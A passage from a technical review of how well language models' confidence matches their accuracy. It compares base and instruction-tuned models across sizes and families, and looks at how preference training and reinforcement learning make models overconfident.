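With an exponent of −0.10, making a model ten times larger divides its error by only $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26. Dividing the error by ten would take a model $10^{10}$ times larger, so a model with 1 billion parameters would have to grow to $10^{19}$. With an exponent of −0.33, a model about a thousand times larger would be enough.

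The researchers conclude that larger models accumulate error at a similar rate to smaller ones when they write prose. This describes Llama 2 and Pythia well, but it understates the effect of size in the newer families. The largest Qwen2.5 has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, and an exponent of −0.13 over that range cuts the error by nearly half. For code, an exponent of −0.35 cuts it by more than 80%. In the newer families, then, error on prose does fall with size, but too slowly for any realistic increase in size to remove it.

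### Why improvement is so slow

The researchers explain the slow improvement with a deliberately simplified account of how a model writes. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. In this account, a program learns from $m$ words of text and writes by drawing at random from the words it has seen. If it draws a word that occurred only once in training, it has no good basis for continuing, and the rest of the text has high entropy. If the chance of drawing such a word is 1 in 1,000 at each step, this will have happened in about 10% of texts after 100 words and 39% after 500. Average entropy therefore rises with length, as it did in the real models.

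The chance of drawing such a word is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

when $m$ is large. More training text makes the old rare words familiar, but it also brings in new words that occur only once. In CodeContests, where $\alpha$ is about 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the chance by a little more than half. In WritingPrompts, where $\alpha$ is 1.114, it cuts the chance by only about a fifth. The researchers suggest that rare ideas in text behave like rare words, so that a larger model trained on more data always meets new ones that it has seen only once.

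The predicted exponents are close to the fitted ones, but it is safer to treat the prediction for WikiText, where $\alpha$ is 0.918, as about zero. Its positive value would mean that more data makes the problem slightly worse. But the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, and with $\alpha$ below 1 the frequencies of infinitely many words cannot add up to one.

The theory is also about the amount of training data, while the fits use the number of parameters. The researchers connect the two by assuming that developers increase both in proportion. Pythia's developers instead trained every size on the same text, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no improvement with size in Pythia. That fits Pythia's results on prose but not on code, where larger models drifted less. The researchers ask for tests on more kinds of text. They also speculate that newer families improve faster because their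 developers added a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied data, but only Pythia's training details are public.

### Lower entropy at a price

Chat models can still write long, coherent answers because their developers can lower entropy, for example by lowering the temperature. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.8 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06 and reduces the entropy from 0.33 to 0.23. But people still choose the second token 10% of the time, so the log loss rises slightly, from 0.325 to 0.337. The model's text is steadier but covers less of what people write. The temperature that removed the calibration error was similar for models of different sizes, as one would expect if their errors were similar.

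Instruction tuning had the same two effects in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and left some of the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much. Larger Qwen2.5 models changed more than smaller ones, but this did not hold across families. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, though the researchers suspect a fault in its published tokenizer settings. They also prove that it is possible in principle to lower entropy without raising the loss, by adjusting each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. This requires a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step, so it is impractical.

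### Confidence in a meaning

A person who asks a model a factual question usually cares about the answer's meaning and not its wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by researchers at Apple, measures confidence in the meaning by asking the same question many times. Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are:

| Answer as written | Times |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 4 |
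| "Canberra" | 3 |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 |

The most common wording is "Sydney", but six of the ten answers mean Canberra. The model's answer therefore counts as Canberra, with a confidence of 0.6. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence roughly matches its accuracy at every level, so that about 60% of the answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) had already studied this kind of confidence in base and fine-tuned models.

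Ten samples are too few for a reliable estimate. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest group's share overstates the true probability on average, because chance helps decide which group is largest. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group will hold on average 62% of ten samples and 56% of fifty. The bias is worst when the leading answers are almost equally likely. Wang and colleagues reduce it by choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its share in another. They also point out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between samples doesn't show that an answer is correct.

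### Why predicting tokens could calibrate meanings

Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a model for being right 60% of the time when 60% of its answers agree. The Apple researchers give a four-step argument that training to predict text produces this calibration anyway.

1. Suppose that on a set of questions, a model's most common answer has a share of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer, until together they have 60%, and raising everything else to match would reduce the average log loss. In this case the loss falls from about 0.696 to 0.673, counting only the choice between the top answer and all others.
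2. The researchers prove that this holds generally. A model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.
3. Training works by reducing the loss. The researchers assume that by the end, a base model has already made every improvement that it could easily learn.
4. A model writes one token at a time, so to make the adjustment it has to shift its probabilities from the first token onwards. That is easy only if it can estimate, before it has written anything, how likely each answer is. It does not need to know which answer is correct, only which ones it is likely to give.

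If all four steps hold, a base model should be calibrated whenever it can predict its own spread of answers from the question alone. The second step has a full proof. The researchers prove only weaker versions of the third and fourth, and they call the whole mechanism a conjecture.

By the same argument, calibration might fail in three cases. Training on human preferences does not aim to minimise log loss, so the second and third steps no longer apply. When a model reasons at length before answering, it often cannot predict its conclusion, so the fourth step fails. Calibration may also fail on questions unlike the training text. The researchers give TruthfulQA as a likely example because it targets common misconceptions, although Anthropic's large models were well calibrated on it when the answer options were labelled with letters.

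To test the fourth step directly, they used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to predict their own answers to school mathematics problems without working through them. When the models learned to do this well, they were well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor when the models reasoned in writing, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. A small model seems to have been at a disadvantage only in that last case.

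### No size trend in short answers

The main experiments covered 28 base models and a larger number of tuned ones, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA's makers chose its questions because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought).

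Each prompt contained five solved examples, and the researchers drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Another model, Qwen3-14B, extracted the answers for factual questions and full-sentence responses, and grouped the factual answers by meaning. The researchers measured error with a smoothed version of ECE, which behaves much like ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and style.

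When base models answered in a phrase or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. The researchers plotted calibration error against accuracy and found no correlation. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish how much data and computation they train with. But these models' parameter counts are public, so plotting error against parameter count within each family would have tested size more directly.

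Among Qwen3 base models with 4 billion, 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, calibration error on OpenMathInstruct-2 was between 0.017 and 0.031 for both kinds of short answer. The error did not fall with model size, but it was already so small that there was little room for improvement.

A small model's confidence can be well calibrated but still less useful than a large model's. On SimpleQA, a model that is nearly always wrong could be well calibrated just by giving every answer low confidence, as GPT-2 XL was on short answers. The main comparison uses only calibration error, so it does not show whether larger models are better at discrimination, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

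### Reasoning and preference training

Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. The calibration error of the three Qwen3 base models rose to between 0.20 and 0.23. Reasoning usually led to the right answer more often than to any other single answer, but not in a large majority of samples. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, the model's confidence is 0.6. If that happens on most questions, the most common answer is almost always right, and the model is underconfident by nearly 0.4.

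The Apple researchers attribute this to the model's inability to predict its answer before reasoning. The drift in entropy might also contribute. A long chain of reasoning gives a base model more chances to pick an odd token and go wrong, which would make its final answers vary more and lower its confidence. This would also explain why the model is underconfident rather than overconfident, which does not follow from its inability to predict its answer. Neither study tested this idea, and reasoning did not always make tuned models underconfident. They were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

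Tuned models were often overconfident in other styles too. To find out which part of tuning caused this, the researchers compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second, a version of Zephyr, was trained further on example responses with the same log loss as the original training. The third was the second version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more probable relative to the other. With full-sentence answers, the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two.

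All three models have the same size and origin, so neither factor can explain the difference. The result fits the theory, which predicts calibration only for training that minimises log loss. But it seems to conflict with the LLaMA-7B experiments, where training on example responses alone harmed calibration. Those experiments used different examples and measured confidence in single tokens, so both results could be right. The Mistral comparison covers only one size, so it cannot show whether preference training does less harm to larger models.

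### Why letters can give a different result

The Apple researchers note that their result differs from earlier findings on multiple-choice questions, where larger base models tended to be better calibrated. One reason may be that guessing affects calibration differently in the two kinds of test. When a model cannot answer an open question, it can spread its samples over dozens of answers, so its confidence and accuracy are both close to zero. On a multiple-choice question, any bias towards one letter makes a guessing model overconfident. If this bias weakens with size, as it may have in Pythia, ECE will fall on multiple-choice questions, whereas open questions had little such error to begin with.

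The lettered format also requires a model to give an answer's probability to the letter that stands for it. HELM found that even a 175-billion-parameter model could be nearly unable to do this. Writing the answer out is closer to what a base model does throughout its training. The Apple theory treats multiple choice as a special case, and a single letter should be easy to foresee, so the theory alone gives no reason to expect small models to do worse. But it predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. If lettered exam questions are rare there, larger models may learn the format better from the same few examples.

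Researchers could test this explanation by briefly training small base models on lettered questions, using the ordinary log loss, and then measuring their calibration on new ones. If unfamiliarity with the format is the main cause, most of the size trend should disappear. If the trend remains, larger models must have some other advantage on lettered questions that does not carry over to short written answers.

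## Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) compares the model's calibration before and after RLHF. On a subset of MMLU, the base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the tuned model 0.074, more than ten times as high. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, so they differed mainly in how confident the model was in its answers.

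Both errors are smaller than they would be under Anthropic's scoring, because OpenAI counted the probabilities of all four answer letters instead of only the top one. This roughly halves the ECE of an overconfident model, so the tuned GPT-4 was probably overconfident by about 15 percentage points in the answers it chose.

The base model's tiny error fits the idea that large base models are well calibrated. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or publish the same charts for a smaller model, so we can't tell whether tuning would have harmed a smaller model's calibration more or less.

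### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on medical questions

In the same month, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, on official practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each model could answer only with the letter of an option, and the probability of the chosen letter served as its confidence. GPT-4, the larger model, seemed better calibrated. When its average confidence was 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. Nori and colleagues suggested that calibration may improve with scale.

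The results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are weak evidence that larger models are better calibrated. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and the two differ in more than size, including accuracy. On the larger set of practice questions, with five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 86.7% right and GPT-3.5 got 53.6%. Suppose two models with these accuracies both gave every answer a confidence of 0.96. Their ECEs would be 0.093 and 0.424, even though neither varied its confidence between answers. GPT-4 could therefore look much better calibrated just because it answers more medical questions correctly.

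Nori and colleagues also had access to the base version of GPT-4, which was 3–5% more accurate on the medical tests than the released version. They charted calibration only for the released version, so the study cannot separate the effect of tuning from other differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

### Why tuning can distort probabilities

If the answer to many similar questions is A 70% of the time and B the rest of the time, prediction training penalises a model least when it gives A a probability of 0.7.

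Now suppose that the model instead earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives A a probability of $q$, its average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The reward is 0.58 when $q$ is 0.7 and rises to 0.70 when $q$ is 1. The best strategy is to always answer A, and the model's probability then no longer reflects how often A is right, even though the reward is perfectly accurate.

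*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains how common training methods produce this result. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, raise the probability of answers whose reward is higher than the model's average. In the example, A's average reward is 0.70, while the model's is 0.58 when $q$ is 0.7, so training makes A more probable. When $q$ reaches 0.99, the model's average is 0.696, which is still slightly below A's, so $q$ keeps rising. An answer with only a slightly higher reward can therefore eventually reach a probability close to 1.

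Developers often limit this by penalising the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. With the usual form of this penalty, a model that starts with a $q$ of 0.7 does best when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{0.4/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A $\beta$ of 1 gives a $q$ of about 0.78, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives about 0.99. Two developers could start with equally well-calibrated base models and end up with very different tuned ones because they chose different settings.

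DPO, the method that harmed calibration in the Mistral comparison, has no separate reward. It trains the model to predict which of two responses people prefer, using only how much the model has changed their relative probabilities since training began. If people prefer A in 70% of pairs, the DPO penalty is smallest when the model has multiplied the odds of A over B by

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

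With a $\beta$ of 0.1, this factor is about 4,800, and a starting probability of 0.7 becomes 0.9999. The model is then calibrated about what people prefer but extremely overconfident about the answer.

The reward can also be biased. In RLHF, a second model, the reward model, usually scores the responses in place of people. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often prefer confident responses whether or not they are correct. Training a model to maximize such a reward directly teaches it to be overconfident. The experiments started from Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so they cannot show whether larger models are less affected by the bias.

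Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2025) on "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences leads a model to concentrate its probability on one response and ignore others that might be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score, and that developers who don't measure calibration have little reason to notice when tuning damages it.

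None of these causes depends directly on size. But if tuning pushes every model towards certainty, it will make the less accurate ones more overconfident. Larger tuned models could therefore have lower ECEs even if their confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

#### Three kinds of further training

To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues trained the tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 further in three ways, using the same data and 1,600 steps each time. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to predict good responses with the ordinary log loss. The other two methods were GRPO and DPO. The table shows averages over seven tasks, including reading comprehension, news classification, trivia and mathematics. For trivia and mathematics, they used a form of P(True) with the replies "Yes" and "No".

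| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the calibration error and improved discrimination. The model already had the information it needed to do better, and fine-tuning led it to use that information. However, the researchers trained the model to judge its own answers on the same seven tasks they used for testing, so the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar questions.

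GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE here. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence, though confidence remained too high. Qwen's developers had already trained the model with GRPO, so its probabilities were sharpened before the experiment began. The experiment is good evidence that prediction training can repair a tuned model's calibration, but it doesn't test how much reward training worsens calibration in a model that starts out well calibrated.

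### Six base models and their tuned versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether tuning changes the size trend. They tested the six base models from Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and the tuned version of each on the same MMLU questions. They ran the tuned models with and without a chat template, the text and markers that format a prompt as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The first three columns of figures give ECE, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the answer letters.

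| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Accuracy, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74.5% |

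Tuning made all six models more accurate but worse calibrated. Without the chat template, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 0.131. Adding the template raised ECE by another 0.027, only about a sixth of the total increase. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so their results could not show whether tuning or the format caused the poor calibration.

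With the template, the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one in every family, including Gemma, where the larger base model was worse calibrated than the smaller one. Tuning also raised ECE less in the larger models. It added 0.100 for the smaller Llama and 0.052 for the larger one, compared with 0.199 and 0.098 for Qwen and 0.360 and 0.143 for Gemma.

The differences between families are just as large. The tuned Gemma with 27 billion parameters had a higher ECE than the tuned Llama with 8 billion. The smallest tuned Gemma's ECE was two and a half times that of the smallest tuned Llama, although their base versions were about equally well calibrated. One would expect this if developers' tuning methods differ in how strongly they sharpen a model's probabilities.

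#### Better calibration or just better answers?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these scores as covering all four options, but the published numbers fit scores calculated from the chosen letter alone. The smaller tuned Gemma, with the template, had a Brier score of 0.416. A model with its accuracy could score no worse than about 0.32 if all four letters counted. The 0.416 is close to the 0.419 that an always-certain model with the same accuracy would get if only the chosen letter counted. If the scores do cover only the chosen letter, the ECEs in the table are closer to Anthropic's kind of score than to OpenAI's for GPT-4. The smaller base Gemma also looks better, because its Brier score of 0.197 is lower than the 0.25 it would have got from a constant confidence equal to its accuracy.

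If ECE counts only the chosen letters and a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That average is 0.97 at both sizes for the tuned Qwen models with the template, and about 1.00 at the smaller size and 0.99 at the larger for the Gemma models. In these two families, average confidence was hardly lower in the larger models, and their ECEs were lower because more of their near-certain answers were right. In Llama, average confidence rose from about 0.86 to 0.90, but accuracy rose by 10 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed.

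In tests of tuned models by Xie and colleagues, the larger models were also better calibrated and more accurate on average. Across seven tasks, average ECE fell from 0.163 for the smaller Qwen3 model to 0.116 for the larger one, and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 85.4%. Between the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, ECE fell from 0.256 to 0.159 and accuracy rose from 72.1% to 81.7%. ECE fell with size in 13 of the 14 comparisons on individual tasks. The exception was Qwen3 on news classification, also the only task where the larger model was less accurate.

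The larger models' confidence was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.810 in Qwen and from 0.749 to 0.786 in Gemma. Calibration also differed by family. GLM-4, a tuned model with 9 billion parameters, was less accurate than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen but had a lower average ECE, at 0.111.

#### P(True) and stated confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models about each of the four options in turn. They measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage the model stated, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table shows average ECE over the six models.

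| Version | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, no template | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, with template | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

These scores do count all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that gave every answer a 100% probability of being correct would have an ECE of 0.75, so the errors can be much larger than those from the letters. With the template, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base version on all three measures. The template itself lowered the ECE of P(True) in three of the six tuned models and raised it in the other three.

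Among the tuned models, larger ones were better calibrated in all three families when measured by P(True), but not when measured by stated confidence. With the template, the ECE of P(True) fell from 0.233 in the smaller model to 0.113 in the larger one in Llama, from 0.214 to 0.194 in Qwen, and from 0.655 to 0.318 in Gemma. With stated percentages, ECE fell in Llama and Gemma but rose slightly in Qwen. With phrases, it fell only in Gemma. Whether larger models appear better calibrated may therefore depend on how researchers measure confidence, even with the same models and questions.

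### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format lets researchers test whether a model's confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models the same question and answer in two ways, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version, the answer appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it. In the other, it appeared in the user's message.

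The models gave more confidence to answers that appeared as their own, in the assistant's part of the conversation, than to answers in the user's message. On MMLU, the average difference was 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with stated percentages and 0.268 with phrases. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since exactly one of them is right. The average totals were between about 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's part, depending on the measure, and between about 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message.

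The researchers call this an ownership bias, and suggest that the model trusts an answer because it would not have given it otherwise. But in the multiple-choice test, they placed each of the four options in the assistant's part, including ones the model would never have chosen. The result therefore shows how attributing an answer to the model affects its trust in that answer, and the effect may differ for answers it actually wrote. They also found the bias on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options. GPT-5.2 showed it too, with a difference on multiple-choice MMLU of 0.076 with P(True) and 0.222 with phrases.

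With P(True), the bias was smaller in the larger model of every family:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3 | 0.164 | 0.070 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.312 | 0.158 |

Stated percentages gave a different result. The bias fell from 0.081 to 0.015 in Llama but rose from 0.195 to 0.354 in Qwen and from 0.121 to 0.321 in Gemma. So larger models are not reliably less biased about their own answers.

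Presenting the answer as the user's is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. It lowered the average ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190, which is still about twice the base models' 0.096. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the base model to judge the tuned model's answers, since its probabilities can be useful even when the tuned model's are poor. The base model is given the tuned model's response, and the average probability is taken as the confidence. A faster version converts the tuned model's internal state into an estimate of the base model's. Across three families and five datasets, the approach reduced ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best existing methods that need no labelled answers.

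### Fourteen chat models from seven series

If larger tuned models have lower ECEs mainly because they are more accurate, then accuracy and ECE should be related across families too. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested this with 14 tuned models, including several sizes of Llama, Falcon and Yi as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The models answered about 21,000 questions from five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. They saw each question with two wordings of the instructions and no solved examples. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the letter the model chose, and computed ECE with ten equal-count bins.

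Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error (ECE) was −0.21. With only 14 models, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong tendency for more accurate models to have lower ECE.

This seems to conflict with the results for Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Across the six tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested with the template, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is −0.87. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but the results within each family show the same pattern. The most likely explanation is that ECE can fall as accuracy rises within each family, but developers' tuning methods differ so much that the trend disappears when the families are pooled. The tests also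 differed, and tuning may have sharpened the older chat models' probabilities less uniformly.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that tuning harms calibration and that greater capability does not reduce the harm. Their experiment did not include base models, so the first conclusion relies on Anthropic's earlier results. The second is too strong if it means that larger models in the same family don't have lower ECEs. It is better supported as a warning against predicting a chat model's calibration from its accuracy alone.

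#### Discrimination did follow accuracy

Discrimination tracked accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC, but calibration error did not. The table shows the open model families with more than one size. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and scores are averaged over all five tests and both wordings.

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7, 40 | 29.1%, 44.2% | 0.518, 0.596 |
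| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 40.6%, 46.7%, 58.3% | 0.573, 0.601, 0.694 |
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 58.6%, 78.4% | 0.712, 0.817 |
| Yi | 6, 34 | 52.1%, 69.0% | 0.668, 0.675 |

AUROC rose with size in every family, though hardly at all in Yi. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest AUROC, 0.855, compared with 0.757 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across the 12 open models, AUROC correlated less strongly with size (0.58) than with accuracy. Plaut and colleagues suggest that more parameters help mainly by making a model more capable overall. The Llama results fit this explanation well, since Llama 3 8B, which is newer and smaller than Llama 2 70B, had about the same accuracy and a slightly higher AUROC.

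Models with similar accuracy could also differ in discrimination. SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, was right 67.2% of the time, almost the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its AUROC was only 0.599, well below GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Discrimination also varied by test, with an average AUROC of 0.719 on a set of science questions but 0.579 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

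A badly calibrated model with a high AUROC can still be useful with a suitable confidence cut-off. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose the cut-off, and had each model decline to answer when its confidence was below it. They gave 1 point for a right answer, none for declining and −2 for a wrong one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 35.2 to 46.5. Tuning had distorted the scale of these models' confidence, but their confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that adjusting a single temperature largely corrected the calibration of its RLHF models.

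### Fifteen pairs of smaller models

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether models are uncertain about the same questions as people, but they also measured calibration in 15 base models and their tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families and had 1 billion to 13 billion parameters.

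On multiple-choice general knowledge questions, tuning made calibration significantly worse by many of the measures. The calibration of the chosen option's probability varied especially widely between models. This probability was well calibrated in most models, but in the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral it was so misleading that the researchers call it "anti-calibrated". The tuned versions of some of the smallest models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, were poorly calibrated by almost every measure.

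Results were more mixed when the models answered the same general knowledge questions without seeing any options and people judged whether the answers were right. Tuning improved calibration by some measures, although it significantly reduced accuracy. This suggests that tuning doesn't always harm calibration, but many of the measures, including several based on entropy, were not probabilities of being correct. If a model gives two of four letters probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy is 23% of the maximum. Subtracting that from 1 gives a confidence of 0.77 instead of 0.9. A change in such a score after tuning may therefore reflect how well the measure happens to match accuracy as much as any change in the model's judgment.

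Moore and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions rose with size in both base and tuned models. They did not report a similar test of whether calibration error changed with size, and none of their models was larger than 13 billion parameters. The study adds many pairs of base and tuned models to the evidence on tuning, but it provides little evidence on whether tuning harms calibration less in larger models.

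### How mixing versions changes the size trend

In the letter test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, every base model had a lower ECE than every tuned model with the template. The worst base model, the larger Gemma, scored 0.103, and the best tuned one, the larger Llama, scored 0.109. Whether a model was tuned therefore predicted its calibration better than its size did, and a comparison that mixes base and tuned models can produce almost any trend.

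Comparing a base model of one size with a tuned model of another misrepresents how size affects calibration. Between the smaller base model and the larger tuned one, ECE rises from 0.066 to 0.109 in Llama, from 0.043 to 0.137 in Qwen and from 0.062 to 0.245 in Gemma, which makes larger models look worse calibrated. Between the smaller tuned model and the larger base one, ECE falls from 0.167 to 0.057 in Llama, from 0.242 to 0.040 in Qwen and from 0.421 to 0.103 in Gemma, which greatly exaggerates the benefit of size.

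A study could easily end up comparing small base models with large tuned ones by accident. Researchers can download small base models, but many of the largest models are available only in tuned form through a company's service. If a study tested whatever models were available, the smaller ones would tend to be better calibrated. HELM has a milder form of this problem because it mixes base and tuned models.

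On the same questions, calibration appears to get worse with size in Gemma's base models and better in its tuned models, so a comparison within one kind of model answers only part of the question. Researchers studying the effect of size need to compare base models with base models and tuned models with tuned models, using the same template throughout. For tuned models, they also need to check whether calibration improved because confidence became more realistic or only because accuracy rose to match it.

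## Confidence that models state in words or numbers

The simplest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask for it. Researchers can prompt the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct, and the model then writes something like "Mercury, 85%". They can do this with any model that produces text.

Most tests of leading commercial models now use the confidence that models state. Many companies hide token probabilities, which is why HELM dropped calibration. Tuning distorts the probabilities that are still available, and so does written reasoning. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has named option C in its reasoning, the probability of the letter C in its final answer is heavily biased.

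A model learns to write "90% sure" from text written by people, so its stated confidence may reflect how people talk about confidence more than anything the model has computed about its answer.

### The first methods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. For each type of addition and subtraction problem, the target confidence was the percentage that GPT-3 answered correctly. After training it on about 10,000 examples, they tested it on other kinds of problems. On questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", stated confidence had a better (lower) Brier score than confidence based on token probabilities (0.220 against 0.374). On multiplication and division, its score was worse (0.155 against 0.104).

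Lin and colleagues could not test the effect of model size. They tried smaller models, including a 7-billion-parameter GPT-3, but these solved so few problems that always stating 0% confidence would have made them reasonably well calibrated.

A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that tuned models could often state useful confidences without special training. The paper compared stated confidence with a sampling measure, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. For GPT-4, ECE fell from 0.078 with sampling to 0.024 with stated confidence on TriviaQA, and from 0.445 to 0.350 on TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the TruthfulQA figure to 0.198. The benefit was less consistent for Claude 1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found stated confidence much worse calibrated than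 P(True), but they asked about every option, including ones the model would not have chosen.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on eight reasoning and knowledge tasks. Most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Average ECE was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.461 for Vicuna, 0.436 for Llama 2, 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues concluded that calibration improves as models become more capable. Their results don't support the same conclusion about parameter count, since GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored worse than Vicuna, with 13 billion.

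A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step on school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064. Repeated sampling gave much better discrimination on these problems. GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.548 with stated confidence and 0.927 with the agreement among five answers.

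### ConfidenceBench: larger commercial models usually score better

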